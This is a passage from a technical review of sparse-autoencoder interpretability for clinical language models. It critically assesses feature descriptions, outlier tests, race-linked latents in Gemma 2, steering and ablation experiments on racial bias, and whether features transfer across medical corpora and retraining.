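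Wu and colleagues found the codes by ablating one feature at a time and recording which probabilities fell. In one entry from an early version, the strongest tokens include "depression", "psychiatric" and "social", and the first code is 311, for depressive disorder. "Social" belongs with the other tokens because, in the contexts, the heading "social history" directly follows a list of past illnesses ending in "depression".

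The entry for failed wound healing is harder to interpret. Its top tokens include "dehiscence", "wound" and "breakdown", but also "and", "first", "sex", "service" and "name", all at nearly the same strength. Several of these are headings or leftovers from de-identification. Two of its codes, 998.31 and 998.32, are for surgical wounds that have reopened. The entry supports the claim that "and" can carry information about a wound, but it doesn't explain why words such as "sex" and "service" do too. An auditor could not accept "and" as evidence of a wound infection, so the explanation would have to point to the sentence that documents one.

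The main test of AutoCodeDL was whether its features affected the coding model's predictions. The coding model was PLM-ICD, with a 110-million-parameter network, and the notes came from MIMIC-III, an older MIMIC release that uses ICD-9 codes. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 38,427 notes and set aside 8,750 for evaluation. They removed features from the highlighted tokens, then divided the fall in the top code's probability by the total change in the probabilities of all other codes. A higher ratio means a more precise effect.

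| Removed from the highlighted tokens | Fall in top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| Whole token vectors | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Random directions | 0.845 | 387.901 | 0.002 |

Removing the dictionary features worked best, but only slightly better than deleting the whole token or removing principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, which need no sparse autoencoder. Removing the features disturbed other codes about 3% less than deleting the token did. One would expect a much larger difference if the dictionary had isolated the part of "and" that concerns wounds. Without label attention to choose the tokens first, the ratio for the same dictionary fell to 0.005. Most of the precision therefore came from the attention weights that the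 method was supposed to improve on.

*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a paper for clinicians, reports that autoencoders gave "more mechanistically grounded explanations" than label attention in a recent medical coding study, apparently this one. The ablation results only slightly support that claim.

Any test of this kind can miss a feature that the model uses, because ablating the feature at a single token may change nothing if it is also active at other tokens. In an earlier round of experiments, deleting all the highlighted tokens lowered the top code's probability by 0.68, but deleting a random half of them lowered it by only 0.05. The remaining half evidently contained enough information for the model to make the same prediction.

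The researchers also tested the method on 12,891 stop words, such as "and" and "of", that label attention had highlighted for a particular code. For each word, they looked up its most active features and checked whether that code was among the ten listed for those features. It was 91% of the time for the L1 autoencoder, the basic design with a penalty on total feature strength, compared with 61% for single neurons and 37% for random directions.

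The 91% is less impressive for two reasons. First, the autoencoder had 6,144 features, while the alternatives had 768. A token's top 3.5% of features counted as highly active, which allows up to 215 features for the autoencoder and 27 for the others. With ten codes per feature, the autoencoder could have had up to eight times as many chances to list the right code, although sparsity probably reduced this advantage. Second, the test measures a feature's effect on codes, not its meaning. It usefully shows that a feature active on "and" affects the wound infection code elsewhere, but the feature could do so without representing "failure of wound healing".

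Steering gave similarly mixed results. Wu and colleagues fed the model blank padding tokens, raised one feature at a time to a strength of 50, and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. The L1 features could switch on 3,449 codes, fewer than the 3,681 that random directions could. A strength of 50 is probably far outside the normal range, since the strongest activations in the published examples are below 0.5, and a push that large may produce some code in any direction. The features did better when the researchers used the steering results to repeat the stop-word test. SPINE, a second autoencoder design with a different sparsity penalty, identified 89% of the codes, compared with 55% for the L1 features and 26% for random directions.

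In a further test, they kept the features and discarded the rest of each vector. They call the results mixed. A randomly generated vector preserved the predictions about as well as the explanation did, or better.

### The outlier test and luck

In *DILA*, two medical experts and the language model took the outlier test on 100 dictionary features and on dense features, which are the individual positions in the coding model's original vectors.

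| Judge | Dictionary features | Dense features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Expert 2 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Language model | 0.59 | 0.34 |

*DILA* bases its claim that its features are at least 50% more understandable on the experts' scores. With 100 features per group, a gap of about 25 points is too large to attribute to the choice of sample. The experts also did better than the language model, which suggests that the model missed the themes of some features.

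But a judge who picks one of five contexts at random will be right a fifth of the time. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with random contexts, where the pass rates were 0.19–0.27. The pipeline tests each feature only once, so a pass is weak evidence about that feature.

The paper's most striking result is that the language model identified the outlier for 3,524 dictionary features and 263 dense features, a thirteenfold difference. Most of that difference comes from the number of features tested, since the dictionary has 6,088 and the dense vector has 768. The language model identified the outlier for 58% of the dictionary features and 34% of the dense features.

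If all 6,088 features were meaningless, about 1,200 would still pass. To estimate how many passes reflect a real theme, suppose that a share *m* of features have one and always pass, and that the rest pass at a chance rate *g*. The overall pass rate is then

$$p = m + (1-m)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

If *g* is 0.20, about 2,880 of the dictionary's features (47%) have a theme, compared with about 137 of the dense vector's (18%). About 640 of the 3,524 summaries would then describe features that passed by luck, and the output doesn't show which ones. Luck would account for nearly half of the dense features' passes, so the correction doesn't favour them.

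One-fifth may be too low a chance rate, however. *Beyond Label Attention* ran a similar test, again with four contexts and an outlier, and included an untrained encoder with random weights. The random encoder's features passed 39% of the time with a language model as the judge and 44% with experts. The L1 dictionary reached 46% and 49%. With 100 features, the five-point difference between the two under expert judgment could easily be due to sampling. The SPINE dictionary reached 56% with experts but only 44% with the language model.

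Random directions can pass because the coding model places similar tokens close together, so the tokens furthest along any direction tend to be alike, even if the model doesn't use that direction. If the 39% rate also applied to DILA, the estimate would fall to about 1,880 dictionary features, or 31%, and to no dense features. These figures are rough, because the two papers trained different dictionaries and got different pass rates. They still show that the estimate depends heavily on the comparison, and an untrained encoder is a fairer comparison than a random guess.

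Repeating the test would filter out most features that pass by luck. A feature with no theme has a 1 in 5 chance of passing once but only a 1 in 125 chance of passing three times with fresh contexts. At that rate, about 49 meaningless features out of 6,088 would pass. Repetition would not filter out features like those of the random encoder, because their contexts do resemble one another.

Even a feature with a theme may not represent a separate medical concept. *DILA* refers to thousands of learned concepts, but several features can have the same summary, as McCann found with the expert labels for grammatical features. Some themes are harder to judge than others. In *Beyond Label Attention*, nearly every strong activation of one SPINE feature is on "atrial fibrillation" or its abbreviation. Another feature responds to food, fluids, stomach emptying and pneumothorax (air around a lung), and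 raising it makes the model predict acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. Wu and colleagues treat this feature as interpretable. A language model could connect these topics in an eight-word summary, but it isn't clear that the coding model connects them in the same way.

The experts who took DILA's outlier test also rated its summaries, but only for the 59 dictionary features and 34 dense features that passed, not the 41 and 66 that failed. By the calculation above, about 10 of the 59 and 16 or 17 of the 34 would have passed by luck, and *DILA* acknowledges that many of the dense passes may be chance. A dense summary could therefore be rated poorly because its feature had nothing to summarise. A good rating shows only that a medical reader finds the summary plausible.

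### What later clinical work kept and changed

Both papers date from 2024. *Beyond Label Attention* used a compressed medical version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters as its judge. Today's models would probably write better summaries and miss fewer outliers, but they could not find a theme in a feature that has none.

Later clinical projects have extended the combination of a sparse dictionary and a language model beyond text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe features of medical images. Just 10 of these features recovered up to 87.8% of the full image vectors' performance on downstream tasks. This measure usefully complements the outlier test because it shows how much of the relevant information a few features contain.

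*Glyph* (2026) covers images, written reports and laboratory results. It uses a TopK autoencoder with 8,192 features for each type of data and joins the active features into one list per patient sample. DILA's features describe single tokens, so one can be attached to a word such as "and", but *Glyph*'s features describe a whole report or image. *Glyph* also notes that standard TopK autoencoders tend to split concepts into narrow features and neglect broader ones. This matters for ICD codes because they form a hierarchy from general disease groups to specific diagnoses.

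Some recent work on medical coding has gone back to quoting the note. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), a language model assigns the codes and quotes the text that supports each one. More than 98% of its quotations appear word for word in the note, and 74.5% overlap with evidence that human annotators marked. That figure drops to 54.2% when the shared tokens must make up more than half of the two passages combined. An auditor can check such a quotation in seconds, but not a feature summary. However, these scores measure plausibility, not whether the model chose the code because of the quoted text.

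## A feature linked to race in discharge summaries

DILA and AutoCodeDL learned their dictionaries from a model trained on hospital notes. A hospital that uses a general-purpose language model could instead start from a public dictionary, whose latents already have descriptions based on web text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) did this in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* with the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each model, they used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 latents at a middle layer and looked up the latents on Neuronpedia.

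Some of the descriptions were of little use for discharge summaries. Neuronpedia described one latent in the smaller model as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in MIMIC-III notes it often responded to aortic and mitral valve replacements and tube changes. The web excerpts that activated it most were about replacing things, so the latent may respond to replacement in general, and the Neuronpedia description may cover only the kind common on the web.

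### New descriptions from hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace relabelled the latents by running the usual procedure on discharge summaries. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B the ten excerpts that activated it most and ten that did not activate it. The vehicle latent's label changed to medical procedures and replacements, often of valves or other devices. Another label changed from highway development to vascular access, dialysis and blood flow, because the latent responds to words such as "bypass". A third changed from goods that need stock management to administrative tasks such as scheduling and discharge.

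The new descriptions are more useful to a doctor, but they may not be more accurate. "Medical procedures, interventions, or replacements" fits much of any surgical patient's summary. The highway latent may respond to the word "bypass" and not to blood flow, which researchers could check with notes that describe the same operation without that word. Ahsan and Wallace set up a detection test for the descriptions, with 15 excerpts from each third of a latent's activation range and an equal number of non-activating ones. But they report no scores, so the evidence for the new descriptions is a few examples that look right.

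### Finding the latent that best predicts race

Ahsan and Wallace next looked for latents that predict a patient's race. They took one discharge summary for each adult in MIMIC-III whose recorded race was white or Black, and left out other groups because the samples were small. For every latent, they kept only its highest activation in the note, which turned each note into a list of about 16,000 numbers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict race from that list, using a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero.

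In both models, the latent with the largest weight responds to mentions of African-American ethnicity. Ahsan and Wallace call it the Black latent. Used alone, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (0.5 is chance).

Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, which Ahsan and Wallace cite as a sign that the probe must do more than detect the word. But the mentions could still account for much of the result. If a share *m* of Black patients' notes activate the latent and all other notes are tied, the AUROC is 0.5 + *m*/2. If a tenth of the patients were Black and doctors mentioned race only for them, 43% of Black patients' notes would contain a mention, and a latent that responded only to those mentions would reach 0.72. The real figure is probably lower, since doctors also describe some patients as white, but the paper does not break the mentions down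 by race.

The passages that activate the latent most strongly are better evidence that it responds to more than the word. Ahsan and Wallace show ten of these passages for each model.

| What the passage mentions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's or mother's race | 4 | 4 |
| A condition more common in Black patients | 3 (high blood pressure in pregnancy, preterm labour) | 3 (uterine fibroids) |
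| Crime, violence or drugs | 3 (a jailed son, gunshot wounds, cocaine) | 3 (gunshot wounds) |

The jailed man in the first model's list is someone other than the patient. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar mixture in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, including a passage about a patient who had been in jail for armed robbery. Gemma and its autoencoders learned mostly from general text, so the association probably comes from that text rather than from this hospital's notes.

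In some of these passages, an earlier mention of race could instead have raised the activation at the word "gunshot", because token vectors include information from the surrounding text. The excerpts are too short to rule this out. Researchers could test it by inserting "gunshot wound" into the note of a patient described as white and checking whether the latent still activates, but the paper reports no such experiment.

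### What the short description leaves out

Llama described the smaller model's latent as the term "African-American" ethnicity, and added "and medical conditions" for the larger model's. Neither description mentions cocaine, prison or gunshot wounds, although passages about them are among those that activate the latents most. Llama seems to have named the largest and clearest group of excerpts and either omitted the rest or described them vaguely.

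Because of this omission, an auditor who sees the "African-American ethnicity" latent active on a note would naturally conclude that the note mentions the patient's race, when it may only mention a drug habit. Someone who searched the descriptions for "cocaine" to check how the model handles addiction would not find the latent.

A detection score might not reveal the problem either. Suppose the activating excerpts in the test had the same mixture as the ten passages, and the judge accepted only those that mention a race. The judge would accept four in ten activating excerpts and, if it made no false alarms, the detection score would be 0.70. This would look ordinary, since Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.74 for latents in general. An auditor would have to read the missed excerpts to learn that they share another theme.

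In the larger model, the descriptions of the next four latents most predictive of race have the opposite fault. They include "References to family relationships" and numbers in dosages and timestamps. They may be accurate, but they give no hint of why the latents would differ between Black and white patients.

### Raising the latent

None of this shows that the latent affects what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents which capture a pattern in the input are rarely the ones with a clear effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes steering as a way to test whether a direction found by a probe has a causal effect. Ahsan and Wallace followed the steering method of Arad and colleagues:

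$$z'_i = z_i + \mathbf{1}_{i=r}\,\alpha\,z_{\max}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = W\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the strength of latent *i*, *r* is the Black latent, and *z*ₘₐₓ is the strength of the most active latent on that input. The symbol **1** equals one for the Black latent and zero for every other latent, so only the Black latent changes. The decoder turns the edited list into the new activation **h′**, and the model continues from that activation. If the most active latent has a strength of 200 and the steering factor α is 0.03, the edit adds 6 to the Black latent.

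Because the latent responded to violence, Ahsan and Wallace chose a question about violence. They gave the models 500 brief hospital courses, the parts of discharge summaries that recount the stay, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no, then give their reasoning. For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with latents for white patients.

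| Model | Latent raised | Outputs that state that race | Change in share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | 100% | +0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | 80% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | 78% | +0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | 100% | +0.09 |

In the larger model, a rise of 0.80 means about 400 more "yes" answers out of 500, for patients whose notes had not changed.

The written reasoning did not reveal the cause. Ahsan and Wallace searched for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none in the reasoning of any steered output from either model. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that the note did not mention race and answered no. After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American, answered yes, and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. The prompt required the model to state the race on the first line, so a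 reader would see it there, but nothing in the reasoning connects it to the answer.

The table's latents for Black and white patients differ in more than the race they represent. In the middle layers, the latents for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers had to use latents from later layers. In the larger model, they also used a steering factor of 0.9 for the white latent and 0.06 for the Black one.

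The choice of steering factor probably also enlarged the effect. The researchers tried a range of factors on 100 separate hospital courses and divided the share of "yes" answers by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model. Dividing by perplexity penalizes gibberish, but the ratio still favors factors that produce many "yes" answers, so 0.51 and 0.80 are closer to the most that steering can achieve than to a typical effect.

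### How much steering shows about the unsteered model

Steering can show that a latent is able to change an answer, but not whether it does so without steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for interventions in general. An intervention supports the claim that editing the model at that point changes its output under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the edited part is the mechanism behind the behaviour.

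One problem is the size of the edit. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered two language models towards simple tasks such as translating a word into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that occurs when the model performs the task unaided. At full size, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference intervention that copied in the model's own activations at every later layer, but less than 2% when scaled down to the natural size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that unnatural activations can switch on normally inactive pathways, with results that seem to confirm the researchers' hypothesis.

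Ahsan and Wallace may have made much gentler edits than that, but they report the steering factor only relative to the most active latent, not to the Black latent's usual strength when a note includes the words "African-American". Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether any real note would put the model in the steered state.

The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so raising it may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" about violence without inferring anything from the patient's race. That would still mean the model represents Black identity and violence partly along the same direction, which is troubling. But it would not show that the model answers "yes" for a note about a Black patient with a broken hip. The simplest check would be to write "African-American" into the 500 hospital courses, leave the activations alone, and count the "yes" answers. Ahsan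 and Wallace made such edits for other questions, but not for this one.

Steering can change a model's mortgage decisions even when its unsteered approval rates barely differ by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names. The researchers then computed the average difference between the activations for the two groups and added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. In some of the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction changed few decisions.

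Vectors made from two sets of names of the same race had much less effect, so the vector did contain something specific to race. A model can therefore respond strongly to steering towards one race even if it treats the two groups alike without steering. The direction of the imbalance does not predict the unsteered model's behaviour either. Qwen2.5 14B also approved both groups at similar rates without steering, but steering mainly affected applicants with Black names.

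Tripathy and Buckmann don't conclude that such a result is harmless. They had another language model search for underwriting instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without openly asking for it. Under the most effective instructions, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Steering may therefore be a useful warning of what a differently worded prompt could bring out. The belligerence result for Gemma 2 is best read as that kind of warning, not as an estimate of how the model treats Black patients.

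### Removing the latent from invented patients

Ablation is more informative than steering about the unsteered model, because it removes only activation that the model produced by itself. Ahsan and Wallace first tried ablation on a simple task in which the models wrote a short fictional case history, including the patient's race, for a given condition. They chose conditions that activate the Black latent and generated 500 histories for each. They repeated the task with the latent set to zero and, separately, with an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

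| Condition | Model | Black patients, unchanged model | With the instruction | With the latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

On average, the instruction lowered the share by 18 percentage points and ablation lowered it by 34. This is good evidence that the models use the latent when assigning a race to an invented patient. However, the method also replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and the paper does not report how much that alone would change the histories.

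However, a lower share of Black patients is not always better. Fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common in Black women, so an accurate set of case histories would include a larger share of Black patients than the population does. The paper gives no target figures. Since the same latent responds to these conditions and to cocaine, ablating it may remove a medical fact along with a stereotype. Ahsan and Wallace say they do not want to erase race from the model entirely, because some of what it has learned about race may be clinically relevant.

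### Removing race latents from realistic tasks

The harder tests used longer texts and questions for which race should not matter. In three of them, the model read a hospital course and judged whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, high blood pressure in pregnancy or fibroids. The researchers removed texts that gave away the answer, then made two copies of each remaining text, differing only in whether the patient was described as African-American or white. A fourth task, Q-Pain, consists of 100 pairs of cases in which the patient should always receive pain medication.

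The outcome was the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". The racial gap was the average outcome for Black patients minus the average for white patients. If a model is evenly split between "yes" and "no", a gap of 0.15 raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 54%, and a gap of 0.51 raises it to 62%.

For these tasks, the researchers ablated every latent whose new description concerned race or ethnicity, after checking the list by hand. They ablated seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

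| Task | Model | Racial gap | Reduction after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 0.15 | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | None |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 9B | −0.20 | None |

All five gaps were statistically significant before ablation. The negative gap means that the larger model was less likely to give Black patients pain medication, while the smaller model was more likely to. Ablating race latents had little effect on any of the gaps, even when done in five layers at once. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected and made the model considerably more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

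In these tasks, the features are nearly an example of ones that are described correctly but that the model barely uses. The text contained the words "African-American", and the ablated latents respond to such words. Yet the largest effect of any single latent on the yes–no difference was about 0.07, and most of the racial gap remained after the latents were ablated.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is confined to a few latents in simple tasks but is mixed with clinical concepts and more dispersed in realistic ones. Other work supports this. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied three language models using MIMIC-III sentences that either state a patient's race or only hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. The neurons associated with the two kinds of sentence overlapped only partly. The researchers then asked the models to guess race from the hints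 while reversing the usual effect of selected neurons. Reversing the neurons for stated race eliminated each model's most common error, but some of the error remained when they reversed the neurons for hints, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. Tripathy and Buckmann found no race latent in Gemma 3's published autoencoders, even though their steering vector worked.

Choosing latents by their descriptions may also have limited the ablation. Of the five latents that best predicted race in each model, only the Black latent was on the list, because the descriptions of the other four do not mention race. The omission matters less when two texts differ in a single word than it would for ordinary notes, where race is mostly implied. Descriptions can also be too narrow. One latent on the larger model's list was described as being about Russian patients, but Ahsan and Wallace found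 by hand that it responded to ethnicity in general. Russian is the most common language mentioned for white patients in the sentences that Hu and colleagues used, so the explainer may have described a local pattern instead of the latent's general meaning.

In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan describes the hope that a race latent will "light up" when race is informing an output, so that a doctor can step in. The case histories offer some support for this. On the realistic tasks, however, this signal would often be misleading, because the latent would activate whenever a note mentioned race, even if it had almost no effect on the answer. In the fibroids task, a racial gap of 0.46 remained after the researchers switched off all nine race latents.

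## Whether descriptions hold on new medical text and after retraining

Neuronpedia described one latent as vehicle maintenance, but the latent needed a new description when Ahsan and Wallace ran it on hospital notes. Other descriptions could fail in the same way, because each comes from one collection of text and one training run. Before relying on a description, a hospital needs to know whether it holds on other kinds of text and whether the feature would reappear if the dictionary were retrained.

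### A dictionary trained on exam questions

One remedy is to train the dictionary on medical text from the start. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon*) argue that a general dictionary uses its limited number of latents on patterns common across all kinds of text. They note that Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, yet a dictionary of 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

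They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. For comparison they used Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the same models that Google trained on general text. The main measure was explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x})}$$

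The medical dictionaries scored about 15–20% higher than the general ones at every level of sparsity, on a scale where a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Gemma also lost less of its ability to predict the next word when the medical dictionaries' reconstructions replaced its real activations. O'Neill and colleagues then tried to predict the remaining error from the original activation with a linear formula. Error that can be predicted this way reflects simple patterns that the dictionary could have represented but didn't. The medical dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was predictable.

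GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each latent after reading 40 excerpts, and a judge then applied the description to 50 test excerpts. The published examples from the medical dictionary include "infectious mononucleosis" and "femur in orthopedic injuries", both with an F1 of 1.00, and "taste sensations" with 0.94. Those from the general dictionary include the word "often" (0.98) and forms of the verb "get" (0.99). The medical examples are more useful to a doctor, but their descriptions are no more accurate, since the ten medical examples and the nine general ones both average 0.95. The medical dictionary scored higher across a larger sample of latents, but it had about 65,000 latents and the general one about 32,000, so size may explain part of the gap. The sample left out latents with fewer than 250 activating examples, which probably excluded many rare conditions.

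According to the abstract, human evaluations confirmed that the features match clinical concepts. However, the paper reports no raters, procedure or results for these evaluations, and the researchers' blog summary mentions only automated scoring.

### Testing on the training text

The comparison favours the medical dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out text. They trained on 49 million tokens and ran the description tests on 49 million tokens of the same 50-million-token dataset, so the two sets must overlap almost completely. A dictionary should do better on text it was trained on, so the 15–20% gain combines the benefit of specialising in medicine with the benefit of training on the test text.

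A fairer comparison would also let the general dictionary adapt to the medical text. A forum post, *Domain-specific SAEs*, tried this with school and college textbooks. It compared three methods: fine-tuning a general dictionary on a subject, training a small new one on the subject, and training a small new one only on the general dictionary's errors. The first two preserved slightly more of the language model's performance than the third. But the fine-tuned features hardly changed, and the same text still activated them most. Reconstruction can therefore improve without new features, so O'Neill and colleagues' gain in explained variance does not by itself show that their dictionary learned medical concepts.

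The post also gives an example of human evaluation. Two raters scored 100 random features from each of the two new dictionaries for how specific they were to the subject, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. Features trained on the general dictionary's errors tended to score higher. The study covered one model and a few school subjects, so the ranking of methods may not hold for medicine.

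Exam questions are also a poor substitute for hospital notes. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of medical entrance exams. Exam questions usually give their facts in full sentences and lead to one answer, while discharge summaries use abbreviations, list conditions the patient does not have, and cover every problem of the stay. One example for the mononucleosis latent is "Positive Paul Bunnell test confirmed mononucleosis in the patient." It is unknown whether the latent also responds to "monospot neg" in a note, and whether its description would still be right if it did.

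*Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) introduces an embedding model trained on both hospital notes and research abstracts, but still warns that shifts between such sources can harm performance on specialised tasks. O'Neill and colleagues propose adding research papers and textbooks next, which would not close the gap with hospital notes.

### Descriptions reused on five unseen corpora

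*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) tests descriptions on text from outside the training collection. The paper comes from Doctolib, a health technology company, and studies a system that searches medical literature. An embedding model turns each question and each passage into one vector, and a TopK autoencoder rewrites that vector using 64 of 3,072 features. The system then ranks passages by how closely their features match the question's. Each feature therefore describes a whole passage rather than a single token.

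An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct vectors might discard small details that determine which passage is relevant. Bouchacourt and Brison therefore add a second term to the loss. For one question it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{NCE}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{NCE} = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here *s*₊ is the similarity between the question's features and those of a relevant passage, *s*ⱼ is the same measure for each of the other passages, and τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one other passage. If *s*₊ is 0.8 and *s*ⱼ is 0.6, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If *s*₊ rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.05. Training therefore favors features that separate relevant passages from the rest.

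The researchers trained on CURE, a set of clinical questions with 244,600 passages from biomedical literature. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. With BGE, a general embedding model, the original vectors scored 53.1 out of 100 and the features scored 57.1. Without the second term, the features scored 47.8.

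MedGemma, a small medical language model, described each feature based on the five passages and five questions that activated it most, plus two passages that did not activate it. Each description consisted of a topic, one or two sentences and some keywords. MedGemma then estimated the probability that the feature was active in a new text, given only the description and that text. A text counted as positive if the feature ranked among its 20 strongest and as negative if the feature was inactive. Unlike O'Neill and colleagues, Bouchacourt and Brison excluded from the test every article they had used to write the description. They then reused the descriptions unchanged on five other corpora.

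| Corpus | Text | AUROC, description | Correlation, description | Correlation, word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (training corpus) | Biomedical literature | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MIRIAD | Medical articles | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Medical Sciences | Web pages | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Bioinformatics | Web pages | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| NFCorpus | Mostly research papers on nutrition | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
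| Biology | Web pages | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The descriptions keep between half and three-quarters of their advantage over chance (0.50) on the new corpora. They do best on MIRIAD, which most resembles CURE, but similarity of genre does not fully explain the results, because they do slightly worse on NFCorpus than on two of the web collections. Descriptions of single positions in the original BGE vectors do worse on every corpus, with correlations of 0.05–0.21.

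In the last column, the word lists predicted activation almost as well as the written descriptions did. A formula built these lists, without a language model, by picking out words that are unusually frequent in the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The descriptions are easier to read, but in this test most of their predictive value seems to come from their vocabulary.

A lower score on new text has two possible causes. The original description may have been too narrow, or the feature may respond to something less coherent in the new corpus. Writing new descriptions from that corpus would help to distinguish them, because the score would rise much only if the original description was too narrow. Bouchacourt and Brison reused the old descriptions throughout, so their results show how large the loss is but not which cause explains it.

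The main test also leaves out weak activations. When the researchers included them on CURE, MedGemma gave an average probability of 0.46 to texts where the feature ranked among the five strongest, but only 0.13 to texts where it ranked 46th to 64th. Texts where the feature was inactive received 0.06, so the descriptions were little help in detecting weak activations.

Five medical experts did much better than MedGemma. They judged 30 passages, each paired with one feature's description, and their averaged answers were right for 27, with an AUROC of 0.92. But the 30 features came from the 60 highest-scoring of roughly 2,400, so the result shows only that experts can use the best descriptions.

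The version with 64 active features was also worse at search than the original BGE vectors, scoring 4 to 8 points lower on all five new corpora. The version with 256 active features scored slightly higher than the original vectors on two of the five, but the BGE descriptions in the table come from the 64-feature version.

### Reading a search result through its features

Because this system ranks passages by their features, anyone can calculate how much each feature contributed to a result without ablation. The contribution is the feature's strength in the question multiplied by its strength in the passage, after scaling each list of strengths to the same vector length.

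One question in the study was what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids, drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, while the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. Three features, described as "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", together added 0.26 to the acne passage's score and 0.10 to the correct passage's. The feature for "infant health" added 0.04 to the correct passage and nothing to the other. This explanation is faithful to a medically unsound ranking, and it shows that the system gave too little weight to the patient's age. The explanation is incomplete, since the four features account for 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the correct passage's.

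A feature's description can be wrong even when its contribution to a score is computed exactly. A question about kidney stones and quality of life activated a feature described as "pandemic impact", which added about 0.03 to the score of the top passage. Neither the question nor the passage mentions a pandemic. The feature may respond more generally to how illness affects people's lives, and its description may reflect the pandemic-era articles that activated it most.

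All six corpora are literature or web pages, so a hospital would still need to run the same test on its own notes, where the drop could be larger.

### Features that do not return

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) examines whether features persist after retraining. Its model, FlatASCEND, reads patient records as sequences of coded events rather than prose. For example, the code LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5 means a result in the top fifth for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The results may therefore not carry over to models that read clinical notes.

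The researchers trained the autoencoder three times on outpatient records, each time from different random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other (a cosine of at least 0.7). At layer 6, only 21% of features appeared in all three runs.

| Layer | Features that recurred |
|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 42% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 6 | 21% |
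| 9 (final) | 20% |

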